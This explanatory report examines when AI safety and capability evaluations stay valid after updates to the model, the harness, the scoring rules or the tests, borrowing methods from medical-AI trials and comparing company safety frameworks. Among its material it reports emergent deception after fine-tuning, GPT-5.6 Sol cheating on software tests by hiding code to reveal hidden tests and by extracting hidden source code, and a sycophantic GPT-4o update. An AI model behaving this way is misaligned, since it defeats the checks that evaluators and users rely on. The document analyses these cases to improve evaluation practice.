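In six of the eight models, the capability score moved by less than two points, while the average shift in behaviour ranged from almost nothing to 0.306. A developer who knew only that the score had held steady could not have told which models' behaviour had changed. Gemma-4-31B would have been the most misleading, because its average shift was also small and only the separate figure for deception, 0.425, shows a large change. A shift of that size would take a model that deceived in half its responses before fine-tuning to 71%.

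Capability and behaviour are not fully separate. Ministral lost both ability and good behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3-8B kept its benchmark scores, but its rate of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers from the behaviour rates. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once and used language models as judges. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left part of the model unchanged.

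A general test of behaviour is a better basis than a capability score for carrying over an earlier finding, but it can still miss the behaviour that matters. Domingues and colleagues also gave all their fine-tuned models Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The scores tracked the overall amount of misalignment quite closely. But when two fine-tuned models had the same score, they typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, about four times the difference expected from chance in the choice of test items. A developer that wants to carry over a finding about deception should therefore test the updated model specifically for deception.

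Few developers would knowingly train a product on thousands of pieces of insecure code, so these experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. An update that had this effect would undermine earlier findings that the model was honest or harmless, though most earlier scores for knowledge and reasoning would still hold. It would also make the detection rate from an old model organism exercise less reliable, especially if the new flaw had a trigger that the auditors had never had to look for.

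### The same model in two harnesses

A result can become outdated even if nobody trains the model further. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and goals. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

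In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation grew long, it condensed the earlier part so that Astra could keep using it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
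|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses came from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and larger at every other setting. More computing did not make up for the weaker harness, as Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, compared with $19,000 for its best run in the other harness.

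*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) had described the same problem with an earlier model. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same pattern.

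The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many readers then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra led by 55 points when both models used the standard harness, and by 92 points in the mixed comparison.

ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, and that a shared harness gives a fair comparison between companies. These are good reasons to keep using the minimal harness for rankings, but its results are not a good basis for a safety claim that a model cannot do something, because people who use or misuse the model will have better tools.

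A low score shows that a model failed under particular conditions. To conclude that it cannot do the task, a developer also has to argue that no readily available change in those conditions would let it succeed. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation suggest that testers support this argument by sorting failures according to how easily someone could fix them. Testers should correct spurious failures, such as refusals or bugs in the harness, or count those attempts as successes. Real failures have no obvious fix, and testers can let them stand after making a serious attempt to remove them on practice tasks.

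A real failure can later become a spurious one. METR's guidelines count it as a real failure when a model struggles, on long tasks, to compress what it has learned so far into the limited amount of text it can consider at once. By July 2026, OpenAI could overcome much of that difficulty on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings. METR had called these categories informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally. It also recommended that, ideally, a second team should try to improve substantially on the original score. If a developer means to reuse a result, someone would have to keep trying after the test is over, since a better harness may appear months later without any new model version to prompt a retest.

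The better harness also brought Astra close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 at every effort setting, so that benchmark, like the biology benchmarks, could now hardly show whether a successor was more capable.

A harness change like this one invalidates earlier conclusions that a model cannot do something, including those that took months of expensive work. Demonstrations that the model can do a task still hold, because anyone can repeat them in the old harness. Comparisons between models tested in the same harness also hold, as long as readers take them as comparisons under those conditions.

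### Three scoring rules for one set of attempts

Scores can change even if the model and harness stay the same. METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
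|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

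Each scoring rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

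METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can also make a change in propensity look like a change in capability. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails the other two. Its success rate is 40% under the usual rule, 67% if the cheating attempts are left out and 80% if they count as successes. Now suppose a new round of post-training stops the cheating, and the model honestly solves two of the four tasks it used to cheat on. Its score under the usual rule rises from 40% to 60%, although it could already have solved those two tasks before the update. Conversely, a more capable model that cheats more often could appear to have made no progress.

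METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

This is a problem for reuse because METR has used time horizons as part of its argument for applying an earlier result to a new model. It had found that small further developments of models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose a risk by automating AI research or by copying themselves and operating out of human control. METR later applied this finding to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no changes critical to these risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or access, and the model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Sol's time horizon could not have been used in the same way, because it varies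 more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

### Version numbers for tests

Inspect Evals is an open library of more than 200 tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software. The library's *Task Versioning* requires each test to have a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect whether new results are comparable with old ones. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently but their scores should stay the same.

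Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative scores. GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3-A of MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning skills, and GPT-5 later gets 0.955 on version 4-B. Between the two versions, the library's maintainers raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. GPT-5 may have scored higher because it is a better model, because it had more time, or by chance, since the standard errors are about as large as the difference.

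Researchers can deal with this by running the old model on the new version of the test, where GPT-4o gets 0.920 in the example, or by running the new model on the old version, where GPT-5 gets 0.940. Either comparison is fair, but the developer may have retired the old model, and the old test may need material that no longer exists. MLE-Bench had already lost one of its tasks by version 3-A because the underlying competition had become unavailable.

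The version number covers only the test, so researchers still need to record the harness and the model version.

Human uplift studies would benefit from a similar record, because small changes in grading or instructions are harder to notice in them than in software. Anthropic's reported uplift for Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from 2.1 to 1.5 between two system cards. If the trial had carried a version number, readers could at least have seen whether the task or the grading had changed.

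When a test changes, how much of an old result is still usable depends on which part changed. If the scoring rule changes, researchers shouldn't compare old scores directly with new ones, or apply a danger threshold set under the old rule to the new scores. They can still rescore the recorded attempts, as METR did with Sol's. If the time limit is longer, the old successes still count, but some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a few more minutes. Similarly, in a trial with people, researchers can regrade the plans that participants wrote, but they can't find out what those participants would have written with another day.

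## How medical AI trials are carried over to an updated model

Researchers have developed formal methods for reusing data from old trials of medical AI. Hospitals use AI models to read scans and to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether these models help patients, but it can need thousands of people, and developers often retrain their models before anyone could run another. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, calculate what an old trial can establish about a model it did not include. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a new trial that reuses some of the old participants' data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorises some updates before the manufacturer makes them.

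### Estimating the effect of a model the trial never included

Chen and Oberst's main example is a model that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its output is either an alert or no alert, and the outcome might be whether the patient survives. In the trial, researchers randomly assign whole hospitals to use the model or to work without one. Chen and Oberst want to estimate the average outcome if the hospitals had used a different model, which they call πₑ:

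E[Y(πₑ)]

Here Y is the outcome and E means the average. Subtracting the average outcome under the old model gives the effect of the update.

Although researchers cannot repeat the patients' treatment with the new model's help, they can run it on the vital signs recorded in the trial and check whether it gives the same output as the old model for each patient.

### The simplest bound

If staff respond to an alert the same way whichever model produced it, patients for whom the two models give the same output would have had the same outcomes, on average, with the new model. For the other patients, we assume for now that the old trial provides no information about outcomes with the new model.

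Let a be the share of patients for whom the outputs agree, s the success rate among those patients, and u the unknown success rate among the rest. The new model's overall success rate, p, is:

p = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, p must lie within these limits:

a × s ≤ p ≤ a × s + (1 − a)

These numbers are illustrative:

| Agreement | Success where the outputs agree | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
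|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 0% | None to observe | 0% | 100% |

The width of the range equals the share of patients for whom the models disagree. A larger trial would measure s more precisely but would not narrow this range. If 40% of patients did well without a model, an update with 90% agreement would have an uplift ratio between 1.35 and 1.6. With 60% agreement, the ratio could be between 0.9 and 1.9, so the old trial could not establish that the new model helps.

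The extremes are unlikely because they require all the patients on whom the models disagree to do badly, or all of them to do well. Chen and Oberst call their own bounds pessimistic for this reason, and suggest that researchers might sometimes be willing to assume that an extra alert does no harm. Suppose only the new model would alert staff about the 10% of patients in the first row, and half of those patients did well without an alert. If an alert cannot make things worse, the lower limit rises from 54% to 59%.

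The group without a model can also supply some of the missing outcomes. If the new model raises no alert for a patient who triggered one from the old model, researchers can look at similar patients in hospitals that had no model. This makes a stricter alarm much easier to assess than a more sensitive one. A more sensitive alarm goes off for patients who never triggered an alert in any hospital in the trial, so the trial has no data on how such patients fare with an alert.

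### What happens when users trust the new model more

Staff do not respond to every model's alerts in the same way. Nurses who have dealt with many false alarms may start to ignore them, and an identical alert from a more reliable model might get a faster response. Chen and Oberst therefore let the outcome depend on the model's performance as well as its output, and make three assumptions:

- For the same patient and the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
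- There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which staff act as they would without any model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

Under the first assumption, outcomes from a worse model set a lower limit for a better one, and outcomes from a better model set an upper limit for a worse one. Only a trial model with the same performance gives an exact figure. If the new model in the 90% example performs better than the old one, and all the shared outputs are alerts, the possible range grows from 54–64% to 54–100%. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can tighten their bounds without adding assumptions.

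The first assumption could be wrong. Doctors may check a model's advice less carefully once they trust it, so the same mistake could do more harm coming from the better model. A trial that includes two models of different quality can test for this by comparing outcomes among patients for whom both models would give the same output. If these patients do worse in the hospitals with the better model, the assumption is false. A similar comparison among patients without alerts tests the second assumption. Passing these tests provides some evidence, but not proof, that the assumptions hold for a later model.

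Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial, with different outputs and a reasonable range of performance. Adding a model that raises an alert for every patient would not help. The trial would then record outcomes after an alert for every kind of patient, but staff would learn to ignore the alerts, so their response would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a useful model.

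### Why the more accurate model can be worse for patients

Chen and Oberst use a simulation to show why accuracy is not enough to justify an update. It has four equal-sized groups of patients, A to D, whose chances of developing a disease are 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. An alert raises survival by about 10 percentage points in group A, where doctors may already be paying attention, and by about 50 points in each of the other groups. The values in the table are calculated from the probabilities they chose, without random error.

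| Model | Groups that get alerts | Accuracy | True survival | Range implied by the old trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (in trial) | None | 32.5% | 30.0% | Measured directly |
| Old model 1 (in trial) | B | 42.5% | 43.6% | Measured directly |
| Old model 2 (in trial) | C and D | 37.5% | 56.9% | Measured directly |
| New model 1 | B, C and D | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model 2 | A and B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

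New model 2 is the most accurate, but it saves fewer patients than a much less accurate old model, because half its alerts are for people who barely benefit from one. The old trial is enough to choose between the two new models, because the lowest possible survival rate with new model 1 is higher than the highest possible rate with new model 2.

The numbers are artificial, but any proxy benchmark could lead to the same mistake. A developer that used accuracy as its bridging test would have replaced old model 2 with new model 2 and lost lives. The trial data led to the right choice because they showed which patients benefited from an alert, and accuracy does not measure that.

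### Recruiting only where the models disagree

Nercessian and colleagues replace the unknown part of the bound with new data. Their design, BRIDGE, is for models that pick out high-risk patients for a further step, such as an extra scan. Researchers randomly assign the patients a model flags to the extra step or ordinary care. When the model is updated, they keep the data on old participants whom both models flag, and recruit new participants mainly from patients whom only the new model flags.

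The effect of the extra step among all patients flagged by the new model is then a weighted average:

Δ = c × Δ(both) + (1 − c) × Δ(new only)

Here c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flags, and each Δ is the difference in outcomes between patients who got the extra step and those who didn't. For patients flagged by both models, the old trial already has a treated group and a control group, which researchers randomly assigned at the same time. This avoids the main problem with comparing new participants with an old control group, as someone might try to do with the 2025 biology trial.

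If the old and new trials would otherwise be the same size, split patients between treatment and control in the same way, and use models that flag equally many people, the number of new participants needed is:

N′ = N × (1 − c)

Nercessian and colleagues simulated a breast cancer trial in which a model called Mirai selects women for an extra MRI scan. They assumed that 2% of high-risk women would have the cancers they were counting and that the scan would reduce that rate by 30%. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An older model, ImgOnly DL, flagged 46.6% of the women Mirai flagged, so a completed trial of the older model could supply 9,503 records and leave 10,889 women to recruit. At $1,500 per research scan, this would save about $2.85 million. A half-finished trial of the older model would save half as much.

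How much a developer saves depends on how similar the old and new models are. Nercessian and colleagues measured this similarity with real patient data. They took the 5% of cases that each new model rated as highest risk and checked how many the old model would also have put in its top 5%.

| Field | Old model | New model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | AI-Density | Mirai | 2.5% |
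| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | 46.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER | S4-ECG | 14.2% |
| Heart disease | ResNet | S4-ECG | 49.6% |
| Sepsis | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | 64.8% |

The two pairs with little overlap had different training goals. AI-Density, for example, learned to reproduce radiologists' ratings of breast density, while Mirai learned to predict cancer. But even models with the same goal disagreed on a third to a half of the high-risk cases. The same team built ImgOnly DL and Mirai, and trained ImgOnly DL on part of the data it used for Mirai.

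A high agreement rate can also mislead. If ImgOnly DL and Mirai each flag 5% of women, and 46.6% of the women flagged by one are also flagged by the other, the models give the same answer for nearly 95% of all women, because neither flags most people. Yet the old model would not have flagged more than half of the women offered a scan because of the new model. A developer that compares two versions of a chat model mostly on harmless requests could be misled in the same way.

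### When the old participants' data are valid

Before reusing any data, researchers have to check that an old participant would probably have had the same care and the same outcome in a new trial. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist with four parts:

- **Population:** Researchers recruit similar patients by the same rules, the disease is about as common, and patients respond to treatment as before.
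- **Outcome:** Both trials define and measure the outcome in the same way.
- **Intervention:** A high-risk result leads to similar care.
- **Implementation:** Clinicians follow the model's recommendations in both trials, and hospitals measure the shared inputs in the same way.

For each part, they list records that can be used to test it. For example, how often clinicians overrode the model is evidence about the last part. BRIDGE makes a stronger assumption about trust than Chen and Oberst do, since it requires patients with the same prediction to get the same care regardless of which model made the prediction. If the populations differ in known ways, such as age, researchers can relax this requirement and compare only similar patients.

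An unchanged model can still fail this checklist. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of doctors starting to offer high-risk women tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Fewer women in a new trial would then develop cancer than in the old one, even if the same model had selected both groups. New scanners or a different mix of patients could also make the old data unrepresentative. If the old trial included too few people from a minority group, reusing its data without correction leaves that group underrepresented again.

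Chance errors carry forward too. If the old trial happened to overestimate the benefit, almost half the evidence in the simulated Mirai trial would contain the same overestimate. A developer that reused data only from trials with good results would make such overestimates more likely. Nercessian and colleagues have shown savings only in a simulation, so it is also unclear how often real trials would pass the checklist.

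BRIDGE needs each participant's data, because researchers have to run the new model on them. A published average would not be enough.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can seek authorisation for future updates in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

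FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI-enabled devices, dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance describes in detail:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They might include retraining on more data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a particular group among the patients it already covers.
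- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The third part addresses the kind of combined effect that OpenAI suspected in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

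The protocol should compare an updated device with both the original and the most recent previous version, because comparing it with the latter alone could let small losses build up. If each update is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity relative to the one before, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. If an update misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave that change out. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

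The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law. Changes must stay within the device's intended use and generally within the medical purposes and patient groups for which the FDA authorised it. A manufacturer will probably need a new application for a significant change that the plan doesn't include or that it tests in a way the plan doesn't describe, and for most changes to the plan itself. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a change requires a new submission.

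One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms and keeps its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no methods for testing it.

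Such plans can still allow the mistake in Chen and Oberst's simulation, because a more accurate model that leads to worse outcomes could pass if the pass marks measure only accuracy on stored data. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to interact with the device. Nercessian and colleagues suggest combining such plans with BRIDGE. The plan would specify what will change and how to check it, and BRIDGE would determine how many new patients the check requires.

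### Why the bound fails for chat models and agents

A sepsis alarm has two possible outputs, while a chat model's answer may run to hundreds of words. Two versions of the model will almost never write the same long answer, and even one version may answer the same question differently each time. If researchers count only identical answers as agreement, a is close to zero and the bound runs from about 0% to 100%.

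Conversations make this worse, because what a person asks next depends on the last answer. Suppose two versions of a model give equivalent answers 95% of the time, independently at each turn. The chance that they agree on all 20 turns of a conversation is about 36%. If 60% of those matching conversations succeed, the new version's overall success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 86%, since the remaining conversations could all fail or all succeed. An agent that takes hundreds of steps on a computer can diverge at even more points, and each step can change the files and web pages it sees next.

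Harmful tasks present another obstacle. A hospital mainly wants to know that an update will help at least a certain number of patients, so a lower limit is useful, but a developer worried about biological weapons needs an upper limit on how many people could succeed. Under Chen and Oberst's first assumption, a trial of a weaker model gives only a lower limit for a stronger one. To get an upper limit below 100% on the success rate of people who receive help, the developer would need a trial that included a model at least as good as the new one. A past trial could therefore provide that limit for a cheaper, weaker version released later, but not for a successor stronger than every model in the trial.

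### What a weaker kind of agreement would assume

Researchers could make the bound informative again by sorting answers into categories and counting two answers as agreeing if they fall in the same category. For a question about a laboratory procedure, the categories might be a refusal, advice that would fail, and advice that would work if followed correctly. Two versions of the model could then agree often even if they never used the same words.

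This requires the category to capture everything in an answer that affects whether the user succeeds. In the medical advice trial by Bean and colleagues, users often missed conditions that the models could name on their own, which shows the risk of choosing categories that are too broad. Two models could both belong in the category "names the right condition" and still leave their users with very different results, depending on how clearly they explained the condition or what they asked first.

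Users must also respond the same way to answers in the same category from both versions. A version that sounds more confident, or flatters people more, might persuade them to follow advice they would otherwise have questioned. Benchmark performance would be a poor measure of this kind of trust.

Researchers can allow for some error by adding a margin, d, for how far the success rate might differ between two answers in the same category:

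a × (s − d) ≤ p ≤ a × (s + d) + (1 − a)

With 90% agreement, 60% success and a margin of 10 percentage points, the range grows from 54–64% to 45–73%. If one in ten of the supposed matches is really a mismatch because of sorting mistakes, the range is also 45–73%, even with no other error. Both problems together would widen the range further.

Only evidence from people can justify a value for d. Researchers could randomly give participants differently worded answers from one category and measure how much their success varied. That might cost less than a full trial, and developers could perhaps use the result for several updates, though they would need to check again if the style of answer changed.

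Researchers could estimate the agreement rate by giving the new version recorded conversations from the old trial, each cut off after a user's message, and comparing its next answer with the original. This tests the new version on questions that people asked after reading the old version's answers. A better version might have led them to ask different questions, perhaps at a stage of the task that nobody in the old trial reached. Simulated users could continue the conversations, but in Bean and colleagues' trial they were a poor substitute for real people.

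### Where the medical methods could still help

Developers can still test for exact agreement in parts of an AI system with a narrow output. A filter that blocks or allows requests is much like a sepsis alarm, so a developer can run an updated filter on saved requests and see where its decisions differ from the old filter's. In an audit, researchers can run a new scoring tool on the transcripts from an old model organism exercise and check whether it flags the same ones. If it does, the old detection result supports using the new tool on those models, but does not show that the tool would work on a new model, which would produce different transcripts.

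A refusal might also serve as the neutral output in Chen and Oberst's method. If the new version refuses a request that the old one answered, and the user then gives up on the model, the results of people without AI show roughly what would happen next. But many users would rephrase the question or try another model, so evaluators would need to check the conversations of people who were refused to see whether they gave up.

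BRIDGE is harder to adapt to uplift studies. Researchers can run two models on a mammogram before they recruit the woman, but they cannot know in advance what a novice will ask a chat model. They could instead divide an uplift study by task. If two versions gave answers in the same category on three of five tasks, the researchers might keep the old results for those three and recruit people only for the other two. This would require participants to do the tasks separately and the categories to be good enough.

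Developers could adopt a change control plan more easily because it does not require the updated model's outputs to match the old model's. Before training an update, a developer could write down what it intends to change, which tests the new version must pass and what result would require a new trial. The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use. In the FDA's example, the monitor's unexpected ability to predict instability fell outside the plan. An update to a general-purpose model may bring many abilities that nobody planned or wrote a test for.

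## When company safety frameworks call for new evaluations

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a change control plan is its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for, the safeguards those abilities would require and the conditions for testing again. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can revise them when they like, subject to any legal duties. The conditions for testing again determine how long a developer can rely on an old result, because if it finds that none of them has been met, it can apply its last assessment to a new model.

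Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used four main kinds of trigger for new evaluations: growth in the computing power behind a model, elapsed time, higher test scores, and their staff's judgement.

### Anthropic's numerical rule and effective compute

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the most precise rule. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

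- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary".

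Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts it for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute as before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic planned to infer the increase from performance. A K-fold increase means that the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times the training compute.

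Suppose that earlier models gained five points on a test each time their training compute doubled. The increase in effective compute would then be:

K = 2^((new score − old score) ÷ 5)

A rise from 70 to 80 points gives a K of 4, which is enough for a comprehensive assessment, even if the developer used no extra compute and got the whole gain from better methods. A rise from 70 to 75 gives a K of 2, which is not enough.

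Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first large training run, but considered how best to do this an open research question. It had no comparable measure for improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts or better harnesses, so it tracked those by calendar months. Preliminary assessments could cover existing models as well as new ones, so in principle six months of improvements in tools could lead to a retest of a model even if it had not been retrained.

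Anthropic compared each updated model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so small updates added up. Two updates that each multiplied effective compute by 2.5 would together multiply it by 6.25 and trigger an assessment, although neither would alone. Testers also had to forecast how far further training and elicitation might improve the results before the next round. If a model was only just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

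### Why the interval grew from three months to six

Anthropic initially set the interval at three months in 2023. Its evaluations were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This made the fourfold trigger easy to justify, because a model that passed with the full buffer could have its effective compute quadrupled before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

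In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold trigger, so the trigger no longer had a specified margin to support it.

Anthropic had also completed its latest round of evaluations three days late, and thought the delay had improved them. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is reasonable for expensive evaluations, since a rushed test that fails to bring out a model's abilities can be worse than an older, careful one. But each result then has to remain valid for twice as long.

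### Risk Reports and what happens between them

Anthropic dropped both numerical conditions in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally.

A new model can still require a separate analysis between reports. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from July 8, 2026, this happens in two situations:

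- Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

In both situations, Anthropic must publish an analysis, but it need not include a new costly evaluation. A Risk Report must give evaluation results for each model it covers, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify grouping them. In a footnote to version 3.0, it suggested that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for each release. The August 2026 Risk Report focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and covers the others in a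 short separate section.

Anthropic has also changed the baseline for judging whether a model is "significantly more capable". In version 3.0, it compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.4, it compares the model with any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. A brief analysis in a system card can therefore become the baseline for the next release, so a series of small capability increases can more easily pass without a fuller analysis until the next Risk Report.

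Since July, a Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that it could prepare reports more thoroughly and keep them applicable for several months. A model released the day after a report's cutoff date could be missing from Risk Reports for about seven months if Anthropic decides that it isn't significantly more capable than its predecessors.

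### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides evaluations largely by cost. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a danger threshold. Deep dives provide further evidence on whether those results are right, and can include expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and laboratory studies. OpenAI introduced this division because its models increasingly improved without a major new training run, and it wanted tests that could keep up.

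OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models intended for release, as well as AI agents that substantially advance what agents can do, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. An existing model needs another review if OpenAI changes its deployment conditions so much that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. A minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, also needs review if its capabilities rise unexpectedly.

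OpenAI thus explicitly recognises that a result can become outdated without any new training. Its rule for minor updates is harder to apply, because a developer can learn that an increase is unexpectedly large only by testing for it. The scalable evaluations have to detect that increase, so their results need to track what a deep dive would find. The biology trials so far give little evidence that inexpensive tests can do this precisely.

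OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o less than two weeks after it published this framework. The rule for minor updates was unlikely to trigger a review of that version, because the problem was a change in how the model treated people rather than an unexpected gain in a dangerous capability.

### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind tests for critical capability levels, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer does nothing to reduce that risk. They cover areas including weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. According to the company's *Frontier Safety* page, the general aim is to detect when a model reaches such a level at any point in its life.

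In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has since described its approach as a "safety buffer", in which it sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. It has also said that it tests again when it detects a significant jump in capability.

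This approach reuses one model's result for models that don't exist yet. It is sound only if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the progress developers make between evaluation rounds. Anthropic's sixfold buffer depended on the same condition, and Anthropic concluded that it could not measure the gap well enough.

Once a model passes the alert threshold, the assumption no longer helps. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed it in cybersecurity. According to an extract from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable in this area but still below the critical level. Google DeepMind could not have learned this from Gemini 3 Pro's result.

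### Cards that rely on an earlier model's assessment

Developers have applied these rules in the cards they publish with new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card both rely on an assessment of another model for the most serious risks. Anthropic's August 2025 system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 took a similar approach under the old numerical rule.

| New model | Model with the full assessment | Reason for relying on it | New safety tests on the card |
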